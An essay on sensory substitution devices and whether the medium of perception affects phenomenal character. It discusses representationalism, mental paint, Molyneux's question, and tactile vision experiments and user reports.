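# Sensory Substitution and What Experience Is Like: Does the Medium of Perception Make a Difference?

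## What the question is and how a device can test it

A sensory substitution device gathers information that people normally get through one sense and delivers it through another. Most of these devices substitute for sight. A camera records a scene, a converter turns the picture into a pattern of vibrations or sounds, and a blind or blindfolded person learns to pick out objects from the pattern. Engineers have built electronic versions since the 1960s, but the idea is older. The philosopher Fiona Macpherson points out in *Sensory Substitution and Augmentation* (2018) that a white cane and a page of Braille also convey by touch what a sighted person would get by eye. Few people with sensory impairments use the electronic devices. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this is because the devices are poorly designed and take mental effort to use.

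Philosophers took an interest because they disagree about whether what an experience is like depends only on what it represents, or also on the medium that carries the representation. Sight and touch ordinarily differ in both, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. A device that conveys a visual scene through the skin could separate the two.

### Character and content

*Phenomenal character* is what it is like for a person to have an experience. What it is like to bite into a lemon, for example, differs from what it is like to bite into a pear. *Representational content* is how an experience presents the world as being, which can be accurate or inaccurate. When a straight stick half under water looks bent, the experience is inaccurate because it presents the stick as bent.

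Representationalism is the view that content fixes character. Its core is what philosophers call a supervenience claim: there is no difference in character without a difference in content. If C(e) is the content of an experience e and P(e) its phenomenal character, then for any two experiences:

if C(e₁) = C(e₂), then P(e₁) = P(e₂).

The conditional allows two experiences with different contents to share a character, so a counterexample has to be a pair with the same content and different characters. The difference that remains in such a pair is a *residual quality*. In *Attention and Mental Paint*, the philosopher Ned Block (2010) observes that supervenience is weaker than what most representationalists want, which is that character comes from content and does not merely vary with it. A good counterexample would refute both the weaker claim and the stronger one.

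Counterexamples to representationalism are easy to propose but hard to defend. In Christopher Peacocke's 1983 example, a person sees two trees as the same height, but the nearer tree takes up more of the visual field. Peacocke held that nothing in what the experience represents corresponds to this felt difference. Michael Tye, a leading representationalist, replied that the experience also represents the larger angle that the nearer tree subtends at the eye, so what it represents about the two trees does differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000, revised 2023) describes many such exchanges, and the representationalist nearly always responds by pointing to a difference in content that the critic overlooked.

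### Transparency, mental paint and a position in between

The best-known argument for representationalism starts from the claim that people who try to attend to their own experience find only what it represents, which is usually called the *transparency* of experience. G. E. Moore remarked in 1903 that someone who tries to inspect the sensation of blue finds only the blue, as if the experience were "diaphanous". In 1990 Gilbert Harman invited readers to look at a tree and try to attend to features of their own visual experience. He predicted that they would find only features of the tree, including its relation to the viewer. If the only things to notice in an experience are the things it represents, then its character seems to consist in nothing else.

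When people try to attend to their experience of a tree, they end up attending to the tree. This shows only that experiences represent trees, which hardly anyone denies. To rule out any additional felt feature, the argument needs two more premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states: any such feature would be open to introspection, and introspection never reveals one. The second premise is the vulnerable one, because a person who reports finding such a feature rejects it, and nobody else is in a position to check the report.

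Block is such a person. He accepts that experience makes us aware of the things around us, but he thinks there is something else in it to notice, which he calls *mental paint*. Mental paint consists of felt features of an experience, over and above what it represents, by means of which it does its representing. The phrase comes from Harman, who did not believe in such features. A portrait, similarly, depicts a face by means of pigment, which has properties that the face lacks. Mental paint need not be immaterial. Block is sympathetic to the idea that science will reduce it to properties of the brain, as chemists reduced water to H₂O, but he rejects a reduction to the redness or roundness that the experience represents.

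Block's evidence is that when people keep their eyes still and shift their attention, the patch they attend to can look larger, higher in contrast or more saturated in colour. He argues that neither the attended nor the unattended look is an illusion, and compares them to loudness. Two sounds of the same intensity can differ in loudness because they differ in frequency or duration, and the listener has misheard neither. If he is right, one unchanging contrast can look two different ways, and content does not account for the difference. Representationalists have contested this. For instance, *Against Block on Attention and Mental Paint* replies to Block's papers of 2010 and 2015, and argues that a key premise of the later paper, about the precision of experience, is poorly supported. The dispute is hard to settle by studying one sense alone, because any mental paint in visual experience always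 comes with visual content.

There is a position between the two. Almost nobody thinks that representation alone makes an experience, since a person can represent red by saying the word or sending it in Morse code without anything looking red. Every representationalist therefore adds some further condition, but how much that condition explains is an open question. Some use it only to distinguish experiences from words and signals, while others also use it to explain differences between experiences with the same content. William Lycan, for example, has treated the difference between the senses as a difference in what visual and tactile states do in the mind. On this middle position, an experience's character depends on both its content and the sense that presents it. Two visual experiences with the same content must be alike in character, but a visual and a tactile one need not be. The position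 therefore suits anyone who thinks that a square seen and a square felt are alike in content but not in character. Tye rejects it and looks for differences in content between the senses as well.

Anyone who makes this concession must explain what it is to present something visually, and must distinguish the senses without appealing to what their experiences are like. Otherwise the position amounts only to the claim that experiences differ in character when they differ in character.

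### Four things "medium" can mean

Writers on all sides talk of the medium of perception, and they have meant at least four things by it.

The medium of perception can mean the sense organ and the stimulus that reaches it, such as the eye and light, or the skin and pressure. Even this becomes unclear when a camera drives a pad of vibrating pins against the skin. The organ might be the camera, the skin or the whole assembly, and the stimulus might be the light at the lens or the pressure of the pins. Macpherson sees no need to choose. She would count such perception as a sense of its own and record each respect in which it resembles sight or touch.

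"Medium" can mean the area of the brain that handles the signal. Susan Hurley and Alva Noë asked in 2003 whether the character of an experience depends on the area of cortex that a signal activates, which they called cortical dominance, or on the source of the signal, which they called cortical deference. The *Symposium on Martin & Le Corre, "Sensory Substitution Is Substitution"* warns that other writers use "dominance" and "deference" differently. In much of the debate, the words describe only the experience, not the cortex. On the *dominance view*, experience with a device keeps the character of the substituting sense, the one that the device stimulates. On the *deference view*, it takes on the character of the substituted sense, the one that the device stands in for. The two uses can conflict. If a signal from the skin reached the visual cortex and still felt like touch, Hurley and Noë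 would call that deference, yet it would support the dominance view of the experience. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many researchers now reject both views and take the experience to be a new kind or a mixture of several senses.

A third meaning is the code, the rule a device uses to turn a scene into stimulation. The vOICe, which converts camera images into sound, spreads the width of each image over one second and represents height as pitch and brightness as loudness. A tactile device keeps the layout of the image and vibrates pins where the image is white. An engineer could reverse that rule, so that the pins vibrate where the image is black, without changing the sense organ.

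Finally, "medium" can mean a felt feature of the experience, or mental paint. This is the only sense in which the word refers to part of the phenomenal character itself. The organ, brain area and code help produce an experience, but whether they make any difference to its character is disputed. A scan that shows activity in a new area of cortex is therefore not by itself evidence of a new felt feature.

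### The test and its two difficulties

People learn to use a device by gradually connecting patterns of stimulation with objects, which they identify by touch or by being told what is in front of them. Macpherson reports that users of tactile devices at first notice only the stimulation on their skin. After long practice, many describe objects in the space in front of them. Psychologists call this *distal attribution*.

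The devices mostly convey shape, size and position. These are *common sensibles*, properties that more than one sense can perceive, whereas colour and temperature are *proprietary*, normally perceived by only one sense. The devices look useful to philosophers because, if touch can already represent roundness, a camera and a pad of pins might give a person an experience with the same spatial content as sight. Martin and Le Corre, in *Sensory Substitution is Substitution*, go further and defend what they call a metamodal spatial view, on which the experience is spatial without belonging to touch or sight.

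Suppose a trained user faces a white disc on a dark wall and has an experience of something round, ahead and to the left. A sighted person in the same place sees something round there too. If the two experiences have the same content but differ in what they are like, the supervenience claim is false. The middle position would survive, because it allows such differences between senses. Testing it would require making the same comparison within one sense, perhaps by training people on two different codes delivered to the same patch of skin.

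The opposite result, that the two experiences are alike, would prove less. It would suggest that the organ and the code make no difference of their own, but it would not establish representationalism. Hurley and Noë would attribute the similarity to *sensorimotor contingencies*, the lawful ways in which stimulation changes as the perceiver moves. With the device, as with the eyes, an object looms as the user approaches it and swings to the right as the user turns left.

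All this assumes that the two experiences have the same content, and strictly they may never do so. Information in the device's signal is not automatically part of the content of the user's experience. A tactile device produces a pattern of vibration that depends on light and dark, but the user may not have been told whether vibration stands for white or for black, or even that the pattern depends on light. The sighted observer sees the disc as white. A representationalist can therefore attribute any difference in character to the missing colour or the coarser detail. Noordhof, in *Sensory Substitution and the Challenge from Acclimatisation*, suggests that the difference in content may be smaller than it looks, because a device could present properties that philosophers have thought only one sense can present, but some difference would remain.

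The best remedy is to compare only the part of each experience that concerns shape, and to require independent evidence for any extra content used to explain a difference. Block makes a similar demand when he says that representationalists cannot postulate contents at will. Without this restriction, no pair of experiences could count against representationalism.

The other difficulty is that a trained user may have two experiences at once, one of the skin and one of the object. Users can still attend to the vibration when they choose to. Ordinary touch is perhaps already like this. Mizrahi (2023) sets out the view, originally from the psychologist David Katz, that touching something involves awareness of both one's own body and the thing touched, and that which of the two dominates can change. So a felt difference between seeing the disc and perceiving it through the pins might be a second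 experience with its own content, alongside the first, rather than a residual quality.

In 1996 Block used this doubleness to argue that experience has felt features that represent nothing. He said that the tingling users can attend to on their backs is a sensation of this kind, which accompanies their perception of the object, and that ordinary perceivers have such sensations too but seldom notice them. Macpherson objects that the tingling may itself be a perception of the pins, in which case it represents something and the example doesn't support Block's view. Her objection seems right, but it leaves open whether the experience of the object, taken alone, has some tactile quality.

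There may also be no such experience. A user might feel the vibration and merely judge that something round lies ahead, as one judges from a ringing bell that someone is at the door. Macpherson considers evidence from illusions, which normally persist even when people know better. Laurent Renier and colleagues used a device that turns images into sound to reproduce the illusion in which two equal lines seem unequal when they lie across a pair of converging ones. A judgment should change once the user learns that the lines are equal, so the persistence of the illusion suggests that the user has an experience. Macpherson replies that the user could be judging that the lines *appear* unequal, which remains true. She concludes that there is no decisive practical test and that each case must be assessed on its details.

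### Who does the comparing

The test also depends on who uses the device. People blind from birth or early childhood, people who lost their sight later, and blindfolded sighted people differ in their brains and memories.

People who have never seen cannot compare the device with sight, so if they call the experience visual, it is unclear what they mean. But they also have no stored images that could influence the experience, so a change in its character would be harder to attribute to memory. Their brains differ too. When researchers applied magnetic pulses to the visual cortex of early blind people reading Braille, the readers felt extra or missing dots under their fingers. In these people, activity in the "visual" cortex is not a sign of visual experience.

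People who went blind later in life can say whether using the device is like seeing, because they remember seeing. But those memories may also fill in features that the device never transmitted. Blindfolded sighted people have seen more recently, and can check the comparison by taking off the blindfold. However, their visual imagery could cause the same error, and they have less reason to keep practising with a device that is slow and tiring to use.

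Even similar people may differ. Four people wore a belt for six weeks that vibrated on the side facing north, and two of them reported a new sense of space while the other two did not. Macpherson takes seriously the possibility that all four described their own experience correctly. She says that hours of training, motivation and the design of the device may also change the result, and warns against drawing conclusions about every user from a few.

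## A square seen and a square felt

Shape is a common sensible, so philosophers can compare sight and touch without any device. Suppose someone looks at a square tile, then closes her eyes and runs a finger around its edge. Both experiences represent the tile as square. If content fixes character, seeing the tile and feeling it should be alike, at least as far as the squareness goes, but many people find that hard to believe.

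Strictly speaking, representationalism does not imply this. The supervenience claim is about whole experiences, and these two differ in content, since only one of them represents the tile's colour. A conclusion about squareness alone requires a local version of the claim, on which two experiences that both represent a property F are alike in character with respect to F. Green (2021), in *The Puzzle of Cross-Modal Shape Experience*, points out that a representationalist can reject the local version and say that what the squareness is like depends on the squareness and the colour together. Most representationalists accept the local version, however. Without it, they could not say which part of the content explains which part of the character.

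### Dretske's claim and Lopes's objection

Fred Dretske, one of the main defenders of representationalism, accepted the local version in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995). In a passage that Nudds quotes in *Is Seeing Just Like Feeling?*, Dretske says that a blind person may know what it is like to see movement. On his view, an experience of movement gets its character from the movement it represents, whether the experience comes through the eyes, the skin or the sense of one's own limbs. Anyone who knows what movement is would therefore know what it is like to see it.

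Dretske claims only that, as far as the movement goes, a blind person is missing nothing about what it is like to see a red ball roll across a table. He doesn't claim that the blind person knows what the whole experience is like, because it also represents red.

Lopes (2000), in *What is it like to see with your ears?*, denies that sight and touch have even this much in common. He holds that visual and tactile experiences have "distinctive phenomenal characters through and through", so that seeing a cube's shape is unlike feeling it. If he is right, the local version is false, because sight and touch both represent the cube's shape but experiencing that shape is different in each. Something other than content must then contribute to the character of these experiences. Ratcliffe, in *What Is Touch?*, groups Lopes with the philosopher Paul Grice, who distinguished what a sense makes us aware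 of from the special quality of experiencing it through that sense.

The title of Lopes's paper extends the question to hearing. If content alone fixes character, it can't matter which sense supplies the content, so a person who perceived the shape of a cube by ear would have an experience that was, with respect to shape, just like seeing it. This sounds even stranger than the consequence for touch, but it is harder to check because most people have never heard the shape of a cube. Sight and touch are a better test because nearly everyone can compare them.

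People who compare seeing a shape with feeling it disagree about how much the two experiences differ. Casey O'Callaghan, whom Green quotes, doubts that seeing a sphere and feeling one must differ in every respect once we set aside the other things we see and feel. Lopes's objection depends on an introspective report, which a representationalist can reject.

In his published reply to Lopes, Dretske argued differently, according to Nudds. He pointed out that being able to tell by touch that something has a property is not the same as feeling it *as* having that property. A person can tell by touch that a kettle has recently boiled, but she feels only heat and infers the rest. If shape were like this, tactile experience would not represent shape, and Lopes would have no pair of experiences with the same content.

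This reply implies that shape is not a common sensible. Nudds calls this a strange defence, since Dretske's book had treated shape as common to both senses and nobody else in the debate denies it. The precision of touch also counts against the reply. Green cites an experiment in which blindfolded people could distinguish a round cylinder from one whose cross-section was only 3 per cent longer than it was wide, which is about as well as people do by eye. Such fine discrimination makes it less likely that people work the shape out from other things they feel, though it does not prove that they feel the shape as round.

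### The range of properties

Dretske had a better answer in his book. Sight and touch both represent the tile as square, but sight also represents it as white, and touch as cold. The two experiences differ because each represents squareness with a different range of other properties. The philosopher Colin McGinn had suggested much the same in 1988.

This answer explains why the whole experiences are so different without giving up the local version. It also offers an account of what makes an experience of a shape visual rather than tactile, which is that the person experiences the shape together with colour. Devices that convey colour by sound would complicate this account. The answer also suggests why Lopes might think that the shapes themselves seem different. Nobody sees a shape without colour or brightness, or feels one without pressure, so it would be easy to mistake a difference in these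 accompanying properties for a difference in the shape.

Block has argued that the difference remains when we ignore the accompanying properties. In his example, hearing something overhead is different from seeing something overhead, though both experiences represent the same location. Michael Tye answered that only the auditory experience represents loudness. Block replied that we can set the loudness aside, concentrate on the location, and still notice a difference. Bourget (2017), in *Representationalism and sensory modalities*, defends Tye's answer and says that he cannot isolate the two experiences of location in imagination, as Block's comparison requires.

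Dretske suggests in *Experience as Representation* that if some difference did remain, it could still be a difference in content, because a visual experience of a property might also represent something about vision, and a tactile experience something about touch. He supports this with an example from the perception of movement. When we follow a moving object with our eyes, its image stays still on the retina, yet we see the object move because the brain takes the movement of the eyes into account. The visual system therefore has information about itself as well as about the object.

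Dretske concedes that the suggestion may be far-fetched, and his example gives it little support. The brain uses information about the eyes to work out what the object is doing, but it doesn't follow that the experience represents this information. Someone watching a bird sees the bird move and normally notices nothing about her eye muscles. Dretske also doesn't provide the independent evidence needed to show that experience has this extra content.

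### Nudds's coin

The range-of-properties answer works best when a person uses one sense at a time. Nudds considers a person who uses two, by looking at a coin while holding it. She sees that it is round and silver, and feels that it is cold and hard, but she can't feel its shape because of the way she is holding it. Her experience represents the coin as round, silver, cold and hard. If she felt the shape instead of seeing it, and everything else stayed the same, her experience would still represent the coin as having the same four properties.

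She sees the shape in the first case and feels it in the second. The range of properties is the same in both, so it cannot explain the difference. The representationalist also cannot say that the roundness itself seems different, because the local version of representationalism rules that out.

Nudds starts from the fact that seeing a shape is not the same as feeling it, and asks what the difference consists in. Many philosophers would say that it consists in what the experiences are like. If they are right, Nudds argues, representationalism is false, and experiences have qualities beyond what they represent. He does not simply claim that the two experiences feel different, because he thinks arguments of that sort are mostly unconvincing. A representationalist can always deny either that the experiences have the same content or that they differ in character.

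The argument depends on whether the second case is possible, in which the person sees the coin's colour without seeing its shape and the rest of her experience stays the same. Nudds says that any obstacle to this is surely only practical. But we see a coin's shape largely by seeing where its colour stops, so covering the rim to hide the shape would also change how much silver she could see. A representationalist could therefore say that the first experience represents roundness as the outline of something silver, and the second represents it as the outline of something hard. The two experiences would represent the same properties but connect them differently, which is a difference in content. For this reply to work, the representationalist would have to show that the connection is part of what the person experiences, and not only part of how each sense detects shape.

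Nudds himself suggests that the representationalist could instead stop assuming that visual experiences share a character. Perhaps an experience is visual because of how it comes about, for instance because the eyes or a particular psychological mechanism produced it. The two experiences of the coin could then be exactly alike, even though the person saw the shape in one case and felt it in the other. The sense organ would determine whether an experience counted as visual, but would make no difference of its own to what the experience was like.

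This has a drawback, as Nudds acknowledges. Philosophers had hoped to explain seeing as perceiving by means of a visual experience. If a visual experience is just an experience that the eyes produce, then the role of the eyes already explains what makes something seeing, and the appeal to experience adds nothing. The representationalist would also need a feature of this kind that separates the five senses correctly, and Nudds says that nobody has found one yet.

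### Green's layers of shape experience

Dretske and Lopes take opposite views on whether seeing a shape and feeling it are alike as experiences. Green thinks they are partly alike and partly different. Seeing a cube is surely more like feeling a cube than like feeling a sphere, but it is not exactly like feeling a cube.

Green begins with a puzzle about sight alone. A tilted coin still looks round, but it also looks in some way like an ellipse. Jorge Morales and colleagues tested this in 2020 by showing people a circle and an ellipse and asking them to pick out the ellipse as fast as they could. People took longer when the circle was tilted, which suggests that a tilted circle looks similar to an ellipse. Green considers the result suggestive but not conclusive, partly because some people may have misperceived the tilted circles as ellipses. If the similarity is real, the experience of a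 shape has at least one aspect that changes with perspective and another that stays constant. Green distinguishes three layers in all and finds a counterpart of each in touch.

| Layer | In sight | In touch | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance from a perspective | The angle the object takes up at the eye | The parts of the body the object presses on | No |
| Shape relative to the perceiver | Layout relative to the eyes and gaze | Layout relative to the hand or other part that explores it | Usually not |
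| The object's own structure | Its parts and how they join | Its parts and how they join | Yes |

The first layer explains why a mug feels different in each hand, although its shape feels the same. The second concerns where an object's parts are relative to the perceiver. In an experiment by Astrid Kappers and a colleague, blindfolded people felt a bar with one hand and tried to set another bar parallel to it with the other. When their hands pointed away from each other, the bars that felt parallel differed in direction by about thirty degrees. The error makes sense if people judge each bar's direction partly relative to the hand touching it.

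The third layer does not depend on perspective. A mug is a cylinder with a handle on its side, however it is turned and whichever hand holds it. Green argues that sight and touch represent this structure in the same way. Simon Lacey and colleagues had people learn a set of four objects built from blocks and then identify one of them. When people learned and identified the objects with the same sense, they did worse if the object had been turned. When they learned the objects by touch and identified them by sight, or the reverse, turning the object made no difference. In a later study, practising with objects at several angles in one sense removed the effect of turning in the other sense as well.

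Goker Erdogan and colleagues asked people to rate how similar sixteen objects were, by sight and by touch. The two sets of ratings were almost the same, with a correlation of about 0.95. In brain scans, activity in an area that processes shape was more alike when people saw and felt the same object than when they saw one object and felt another.

These experiments are good evidence that sight and touch share a representation of shape, but they do not directly show that the two senses share any phenomenal character. Green argues that they do, on either of two views of what determines it. If character depends on the properties we perceive, the senses share some of it because they present the same structure. If it depends on the brain, they share some because the same brain states represent that structure in both cases. The second argument is less secure, because someone who thinks character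 depends on activity in many brain areas at once, including areas specific to touch, could accept all the evidence and still deny that seeing and feeling a mug have any character in common.

Green also answers Block by arguing that we cannot imagine the structure of a mug by itself. We have to picture the mug from some angle or imagine feeling it against some part of the body, so a perspective that belongs to one sense always comes with the structure. This would explain why Lopes finds a difference throughout the experience, even if part of it is common to both senses.

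If Green is right, however, nobody can confirm by introspection that the shared part exists, because nobody can attend to it by itself. Green's evidence for the shared part is that seeing a wrench is more like feeling a wrench than like feeling a screwdriver. Lopes could agree but say that the resemblance lies in what the experiences represent, not in what they are like.

Green thinks the proposal helps representationalism but does not establish it. The shared layer has the same content and character in both senses, as the local version requires. It is less clear that the first layer fits representationalism. If visual experience represents the angle a coin takes up at the eye, sight and touch differ in content in this layer. But the tilted coin may resemble an ellipse because of the format in which vision represents it, rather than because of anything vision represents. In that case, the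 difference may be closer to mental paint. Green leaves the question open.

When a camera drives a pad of pins, a tilted disc produces an ellipse on the skin, which does not happen when a person picks up a disc. The device therefore gives touch a kind of perspective that normally belongs to sight. If a user's experience differs from a sighted person's, it matters which layer the difference is in.

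### Weger's two kinds of cubical

In 1688 William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a man born blind, who had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell which was which just by looking if he gained his sight. A representationalist might say yes, because the man's new visual experiences would represent shapes he already knew. Weger (2024), in *Representationalism and Molyneux's question*, objects that this answer would implausibly require a newly sighted person to say that seeing the cube was no different from feeling it.

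Weger presents the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Any two perceptual experiences with the same content are alike in character.
2. Visual and tactile experiences of a cube have the same content.
3. Visual and tactile experiences of a cube differ in character.

Opponents of representationalism reject the first claim. The middle position between representationalism and mental paint accepts it only for experiences within a single sense. Weger thinks this gives up the main idea of representationalism, because the way a sense presents its content then explains what the experience is like. Bourget adds that the middle position has trouble with experiences that involve two senses at once. When we see a dog and hear it bark, we experience the dog as the source of the noise, and it isn't obvious which sense presents that connection.

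Weger rejects the second claim for shape itself, without relying on the colour or temperature that comes with it. On his view, sight represents the cube as having one property, which he calls cubical-V, and touch represents it as having another, cubical-T.

To support this, he uses *quality spaces*, which are maps of how similar the qualities in one sense are to each other. In the map for colour, red is closer to orange than to green. Researchers can build such a map by finding the smallest differences that a person can detect. David Rosenthal, who developed this approach, holds that two stimuli belong to the same sense if a series of barely noticeable changes leads from one to the other. Such a series leads from a red patch to a green one, but not to pressure on a fingertip. Sight and touch therefore have separate quality spaces. Rosenthal also applies this to shape, because we see shapes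 by the boundaries of colours and feel them by the boundaries of pressure and texture.

Weger adds that an object could have either of his two properties without the other. A perfectly transparent cube would be cubical-T but not cubical-V, and a hologram of a cube would be cubical-V but not cubical-T.

We can describe these examples without positing two shape properties. A transparent cube is still a cube, and we might just say that nobody can see its shape. A hologram looks like a solid cube, and we might say that its appearance is misleading. Weger's proposal also has much the same problem as Dretske's reply to Lopes. If sight represents one shape property and touch another, it is no longer clear that the two senses represent the same shape. Rosenthal avoids this problem by saying that we perceive the same physical shapes through both senses, and that only the mental qualities differ.

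The greater difficulty is that quality spaces do not show whether the qualities of sight and touch are properties that experience represents objects as having or features of the experience itself. Experiments on what people can tell apart may show that the qualities differ, but Weger accepts that the theory is compatible with either account of what they are. Block could adopt the same quality spaces and call the qualities mental paint.

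Weger thinks the answer to Molyneux's question depends on whether people are born with a link between the two spaces or have to learn it. The evidence is mixed. Andrew Meltzoff found that month-old babies could match a pacifier they saw to one they had only felt, but Rosenthal objects that they might already have learned to do this. Richard Held and colleagues found that people born blind who gained sight through treatment could not at first match what they saw to what they had felt, although they soon learned to. John Schwenkler suggests that these people may not yet have been able to see three-dimensional shapes well enough. Weger leans towards answering no, but says that his view does not depend on that answer.

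Testing whether a newly sighted person can recognise a cube by sight would not settle whether seeing a cube is like feeling one. She might recognise it at once because of an inborn link between two very different experiences, or fail to recognise it because her new sight was still too poor to show her its shape.

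## The camera and the vibrating chair: what users of tactile vision report

Feeling a tile and seeing it differ in more than the sense involved, because the finger touches the tile while the eye views it from a distance and at an angle. In 1969 the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and four colleagues described in *Nature* a tactile vision substitution system that removed much of this difference by letting blind people point a camera around a room and feel the picture on their backs.

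### From the camera to the skin

*Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) gave a fuller account of the same team's work a year later. It describes a dental chair whose back held 400 small vibrators in a 20-by-20 grid, spaced 12 millimetres apart and covering an area about 25 centimetres square. The person in the chair aimed a tripod-mounted television camera by turning two wheels. Each vibrator buzzed only when its region of the picture was bright, so the machine conveyed no shades of grey.

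Suppose a white square card lies flat on a dark table, and the camera is aimed down at it from about 20 degrees above the horizontal, as in the team's experiments with tabletop scenes. In the picture, the card's depth is about a third of its width, because the sine of 20 degrees is 0.34. If the image is twelve vibrators wide, it is about four high, and the user feels a buzzing patch on the back some 13 centimetres across and less than 4 centimetres high. The patch slides to the left when the user turns the camera to the right, and it grows when the camera zooms in. With practice, a user who at first reported a buzzing patch would report a square card lying on the table.

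The team tested 25 people who had been blind from birth, five who had lost their sight in childhood, and more than 50 sighted people. Everyone could centre a large white circle or follow a moving stripe almost at once. Telling a circle from a square or a triangle took longer. With the camera fixed and nobody correcting their mistakes, people still scored close to chance after 60 trials. With correction, they reached 60 per cent correct after 54 trials and took about six seconds per answer. When they could also sweep the camera across the shapes, they got every answer right by the last 18 of 54 trials, in a second or less.

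Seven of the people blind from birth practised for more than 40 hours each. They learned to recognise about 25 things, including a coffee cup, a telephone and a stuffed animal. A new object could take up to 15 minutes to identify, but by its fifth appearance they often needed less than ten seconds. They could also describe how several objects were arranged on a table, even when one partly hid another. *Seeing with the Brain* (Bach-y-Rita, Tyler and Kaczmarek, 2003) reports that later users of similar machines could bat a ball as it rolled off a table, and that a blind worker inspected and assembled parts on an electronics production line by pressing his abdomen against a grid of 100 vibrators.

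Two of White and colleagues' 1970 experiments came close to the comparison philosophers want, because they gave two groups the same coarse pattern through different senses. Sighted people judged the pattern on a monitor that showed which of the 400 vibrators were active, while experienced blind users judged it on their backs. When asked whether stripes were vertical or horizontal, the two groups made one mistake between them in 480 judgments, and the blind group took only a tenth of a second longer. On a harder task, judging which way a checkerboard sloped, the blind group was right 83 per cent of the time and the sighted group 97 per cent. The blind group also took three times as long, probably because they had to turn the wheels to scan the picture.

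These results show that the skin can deliver much of the same spatial information as the eye. The team measured accuracy and speed, so the results don't show whether feeling the stripes was like seeing them. The evidence about the experiences themselves comes mostly from what users said.

### In front of the camera

The most famous finding in the *Nature* article by Bach-y-Rita's team is that the information "seems to come from in front of the camera" and not from the vibrators on the user's back (quoted by Martin and Le Corre). White and colleagues added that people described objects in front of them when they moved the camera themselves, but feelings on their backs when it was fixed. According to *From Sensory Substitution to Perceptual Supplementation*, the shift from feelings on the back to objects in front comes gradually, after about fifteen hours of learning.

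The two descriptions differ slightly, because something can seem to be in front of a camera on a tripod without seeming to be in any particular direction from one's own body. Readers cannot tell which description is closer to what users said, because the articles mostly paraphrase the users' words. Froese and Spiers (2007), in *Toward a Phenomenological Pragmatics of Enactive Perception*, complain that philosophers are left interpreting the experimenters' interpretations. Deroy and Auvray (2012), in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, warn that the evidence for distal attribution with tactile devices comes mostly from subjective reports, and that the claim still needs testing with the standard methods of perceptual psychology.

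A few observations do not rely on users' descriptions alone. When someone suddenly turned the camera's zoom lever, expanding the pattern of vibration on users' backs, some users ducked. They presumably had no time to reason that an object was approaching. But a sudden burst of vibration might make anyone flinch, and it would help to know whether people duck as often when the vibration gets stronger without spreading.

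Another user was a blind psychologist who had taught students for years that objects look larger as they come closer. In the chair, he felt an object's pattern grow as it approached the camera, and for the first time he experienced the relation he had been teaching. White and colleagues treat this as a change in perception. He could also have suddenly understood what the vibration meant, which would feel like a discovery too.

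Third, nobody noticed that the grid had a silent strip down the middle, at least twice as wide as the normal gap between columns. A stripe that moved across the picture seemed to travel smoothly, though the vibration jumped across the middle of the grid. This is what one would expect if people were perceiving the stripe and not their skin. However, people are poor at telling exactly where something touches their back, so even untrained people might miss a gap of two or three centimetres.

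### Guarniero's account

G. Guarniero, a philosophy student blind from birth, trained on the machine and published *Experience of Tactile Vision* (1974), the best-known account by a user.

Guarniero wrote that soon after he learned to scan with the camera, the sensations stopped feeling as if they were on his back. He became less and less aware of the vibrating pins. Instead, he became aware of objects that had "a top and a bottom; a right side and a left". This was new for someone who knew objects mainly by handling them, because a cup in the hand has a rim and a base but no position in a scene.

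The objects lay in an ordered two-dimensional space, without depth, and Guarniero could not say precisely where that space was. The vibration no longer seemed to be on his back, but the objects did not seem to be at a definite distance either. This is a more modest claim than the usual summary that users perceive objects out in front of them. *Neither Touch nor Vision* mentions that users of a later device, which presents a camera's picture on the forehead through 512 electrodes, also typically report two-dimensional experiences.

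White and colleagues' users could say which of two objects on a table was farther away. Such judgments are weak evidence that anyone experienced depth, so they don't clearly contradict Guarniero. When the camera views a table from above, the farther object appears higher in the picture. A user who felt only a flat arrangement could learn this rule and answer correctly.

Guarniero's report has some advantages over the experimenters' summaries. He was describing his own experience, and he had no visual memories to fill in missing details. He also reported limits that his trainers had no reason to encourage, so he is unlikely to have been just repeating what they hoped to hear. As a philosopher, he was probably more careful than most people to distinguish where a sensation seems to be from where its cause is.

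The same training could have shaped what he noticed. He was interested in how the senses present space, later the subject of his doctoral dissertation, and he described his experience in those terms. He also could not compare it with sight. And he was only one user, whereas White and colleagues found "profound individual differences" among people who used the machine. Some needed many hours before they could detect details inside an outline, while one described the shape of a hole in an object in his first session.

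If we accept Guarniero's careful report, a person can perceive objects through vibration on the back without the vibration seeming to be there. One report can't show how common this is, and his doesn't show that his experience had lost every tactile quality, since he could have been less aware of the pins and still able to feel them. Gapenne (2014), in *The co-constitution of the self and the world*, asks whether years of use would make the sensations on the skin as inaccessible as the stimulation of our own retinas, but nobody has used the machine long enough to find out.

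### Does the user have to control the camera?

White and colleagues proposed an explanation for the change in where things seem to be. When you turn your eyes, the image on each retina shifts in a way that depends exactly on how you turned them, and you experience a stable world. They suggested that people experience the cause of stimulation as something outside them if and only if the stimulation is linked to their own movements in the same kind of way. Without such a link, they added, stimulation should seem to come from the perceiver's own body or from a world that is itself shifting. Hurley and Noë agree that users have to move the camera, because they think this is the only way users can learn how the stimulation depends on movement.

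Some of the team's own results complicate the claim that control is necessary. The experienced users who judged stripes accurately hardly moved the camera, so recognising a pattern does not always require movement. In another experiment, two white rods turned slowly on a turntable in front of the camera. Some sighted people described the rods as moving in depth the first time they felt the display, even though they did not control the motion. Several blind users, however, experienced the depth only after an hour with a pair of linked turntables, in which turning one by hand also turned an object in front of the camera.

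The claim that control is sufficient is easier to test. Users normally know what the device is for, and Deroy and Auvray point out that many are told how it works. Someone who knows that a camera is pointing at a table has good reason to describe a table, whatever the experience is like. In *There Is Something Out There*, Malika Auvray and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem by telling sixty people nothing about the device they used, which turned the picture from a head-mounted camera into sound.

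The study divided distal attribution into three parts: noticing that one's movements affect the stimulation, believing that one is moving in a space, and believing that the space contains an object. The researchers varied whether the sound depended on participants' movements, whether participants handled an object directly or indirectly, and whether the object had a background. Participants rated several possible explanations of what was happening, both before and after they could interrupt the sound by putting an obstacle in front of the camera.

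People generally discovered that their movements affected the sound, but they were less likely to infer that there was a space or an object beyond the device. Gapenne compares this study with a similar one from 1986 that used vibration, and says that even the link with movement was not obvious to everyone and that participants had great difficulty considering that the source might be external and distant. The difficulty makes sense because the link between movement and stimulation can be explained without a distant object. One explanation on offer was that sensors on the head and hand changed the stimulation whenever they moved.

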